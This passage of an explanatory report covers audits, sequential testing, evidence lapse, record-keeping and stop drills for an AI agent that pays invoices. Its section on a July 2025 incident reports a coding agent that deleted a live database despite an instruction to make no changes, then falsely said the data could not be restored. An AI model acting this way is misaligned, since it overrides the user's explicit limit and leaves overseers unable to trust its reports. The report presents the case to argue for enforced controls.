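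These chances also assume that the auditor recognises every error. At least four of the 9.5 errors come from missing facts, so an auditor who checks only the usual documents can find at most 5.5. That cuts the chance for 300 audits from 25% to 15%. The auditor therefore needs supplier and card statements too.

#### Weighting the sample towards risk

The company can also audit doubtful payments more heavily. Its triggers leave 8,920 payments a month unreviewed, six of them wrong. In its earlier ranking, the 4,000 most doubtful of these contained four of the six errors. Drawing a sample of 300 from those 4,000 instead of from all 8,920 raises the chance of including an error only from 18% to 26%, because the ranking is poor.

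The company should still audit some of the other 4,920 payments, because a new kind of error could otherwise go unnoticed there. Suppose it takes 240 audits from the doubtful group and 60 from the rest. To estimate the total number of errors, it has to count each error in the first group about 17 times and each error in the second 82 times. A single error among the 60 would put the estimate for that group at 82 wrong payments a month, which is far too rough to act on without more audits.

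#### Updating after each case

Instead of waiting for the end of the month, the company can update its conclusion after each audit. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. For this company, it would compare two possible error rates, 9.5 in 10,000 and the target of one in 10,000:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. For each wrong payment, multiply the score by 9.5, because a wrong payment is 9.5 times as likely at the higher rate.
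3. For each correct payment, multiply it by 0.99915, because a correct payment is slightly less likely at the higher rate.
4. If the score reaches 19, send the agent back a stage. If it falls to 1/19, accept the lower rate.

These limits keep the chance of a wrong conclusion to about 5% in either direction. Two wrong payments within roughly the first 1,800 audits are enough to send the agent back, while accepting the lower rate takes about 3,460 correct payments in a row. A test with a fixed sample size would need roughly 6,600 audits for the same protection.

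The method also lets the company check the score as often as it likes, whereas checking an ordinary test repeatedly produces more false alarms. But the method only chooses between the two rates, so if the true rate is three in 10,000, it may accept an agent that exceeds the error budget. At 300 audits a month, completing 3,460 audits without an error takes nearly a year, and the agent has to stay the same throughout.

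### When old evidence stops counting

Agents rarely stay the same for a year. In the MLCommons draft, every claim about an agent's reliability has a validity window, a period after which it lapses, and an invalidation list of changes that can end it sooner. Hsu and colleagues put these changes on the list:

- use in a new kind of work
- a more consequential class of action
- removal of a critical control
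- new access
- new ways for agents to delegate to one another
- a change to the model or the surrounding software that could alter the behaviour already tested

Some changes void the whole claim, and others require only a partial retest. The payment company might apply the idea like this:

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces the model | Replay archived invoices, then run the new version beside the old one |
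| New tool | The agent can now search old emails | Retest every task that can use the tool |
| Wider permissions | The agent may release payments up to $50,000 instead of $20,000 | A person approves every payment between the two limits |
| Changed inputs | A large supplier redesigns its invoices | A person approves that supplier's payments until the company has enough results |

The change in the last row is the easiest to miss, because nobody at the company has changed a setting and a list of software changes won't include it. The company has to notice the new format from its monitoring, for instance when one supplier's escalations suddenly rise. Hsu and colleagues also suggest letting a claim lapse after a set number of days unless somebody renews it with fresh evidence, which is a sensible precaution against changes nobody noticed.

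The rule makes small audits even weaker evidence. If the provider replaces the model every four months, 300 audits a month add up to only 1,200 per version. Even if those audits find no errors, they can't rule out 25 wrong payments a month. The company therefore has to rely more on replaying its archive after each model change.

If every update sent the agent back to the first stage, the company would have a reason to postpone updates, including ones that fix security problems. Partial retesting gives it less reason to delay, but somebody has to know which parts a change affects. This problem is larger for banks that build many agents on one platform, since one faulty component can affect every agent. Hsu and colleagues want such platforms to record which agents depend on each component, so that updating a component voids only the claims that rest on it.

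In Utah, a change to the system could easily pass for an improvement. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some referrals overly cautious. Under the MLCommons rule, the 91% agreement rate would then apply only to the old version. The extra renewals would also be the cases that version was least willing to approve. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford calls the wider danger "scope creep", in which a vendor may face less scrutiny for later changes than for the original product.

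### Records that explain a payment

When a supplier complains in March about a payment from November, running the invoice again won't show what happened. The model may give a different answer, or the provider may have retired it. The company needs a record of the original run, including:

- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and rules in force
- the invoice as it arrived, and everything the tools returned
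- the form that the agent submitted, and the result of each hard check
- what the reviewer's screen showed, what the reviewer decided and how long it took
- the bank's confirmation

The third and fourth items let the company tell a bad proposal from a bad review. If the reviewer's screen showed the deposit on the pump motor, the company needs a different remedy than if the search never found it.

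Hsu and colleagues also want a cryptographic hash for each part of the evidence. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single digit in the file changes the code. If the company stores the codes where the agent and its operators can't alter them, an auditor can detect later edits. A hash can't show that the original record was complete, so the daily comparison with the bank statement is still necessary.

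### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes. According to his public posts, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. It also reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

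The missing condition belongs to the first stage. The agent was still on trial, but it could write to live data because the application used the same database for development and real use. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to a language model, and no software enforced it. Second-stage approval might also have prevented the deletion, if the software had held the command until Lemkin approved it.

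Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, along with a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. The agent needed hard limits like these before it started. An agent's account of the damage may also be wrong, as the false report about the backup showed, so staff should practise restoring their data to find out whether they can.

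### Stopping, and working by hand

The payment company should practise stopping its agent during working hours, without warning the people on duty. It should measure the time between the decision to stop and the last payment to leave. At one payment a minute, a stop that takes 20 minutes lets out another 20 payments, worth $100,000 on average. The company should also check what happened to payments already on their way, since a clerk who sends them again by hand could pay them twice.

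Somebody then has to do the agent's work. If paying an invoice by hand takes six minutes, 10,000 invoices a month take 1,000 hours, which is full-time work for six to seven employees. A company that has kept only one reviewer can't pay them all by hand, so it needs a list of suppliers to pay first and an arrangement for temporary staff.

The people who remain also need practice. Hsu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to take over in the hardest situations while removing the routine work that kept them skilled. The company could have clerks pay a random 200 invoices by hand each month, which takes about 20 hours. If the agent prepares the same invoices without paying them, the company can also compare its recent work with the clerks'.

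### After an error

When somebody finds a wrong payment, staff should first hold similar payments and call the bank. They should save the records before anyone restarts or updates the agent. They then need to search past payments for the same fault, because a misread digit or a missing rule may have affected other invoices.

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, which helps identify what needs fixing. If the company pays $5,000 for the pump motor instead of $4,000, the model may have misread the email about the deposit, which is a failure of a component. Or the agent may have skipped the search for deposits, which is a failure in how it works through the task. If it released the payment without the required approval, it exceeded its authority. If nobody in purchasing told accounts about the deposit, the failure lies in the organisation, and a better model won't fix it. One error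 can involve failures at several levels.

The company needn't move the agent back a stage after a single wrong payment, since the error budget allows one a month. But it should respond more strongly to an error that reveals a broken control than to an ordinary misreading. If a payment goes out without a required approval, the company should stop the agent at once, even if the amount and the payee were right.

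The repair also counts as a change. If the company rewrites the agent's instructions so that the agent always searches for deposits, the company has to retest the payments those instructions affect. A person should approve those payments until the company has the test results.
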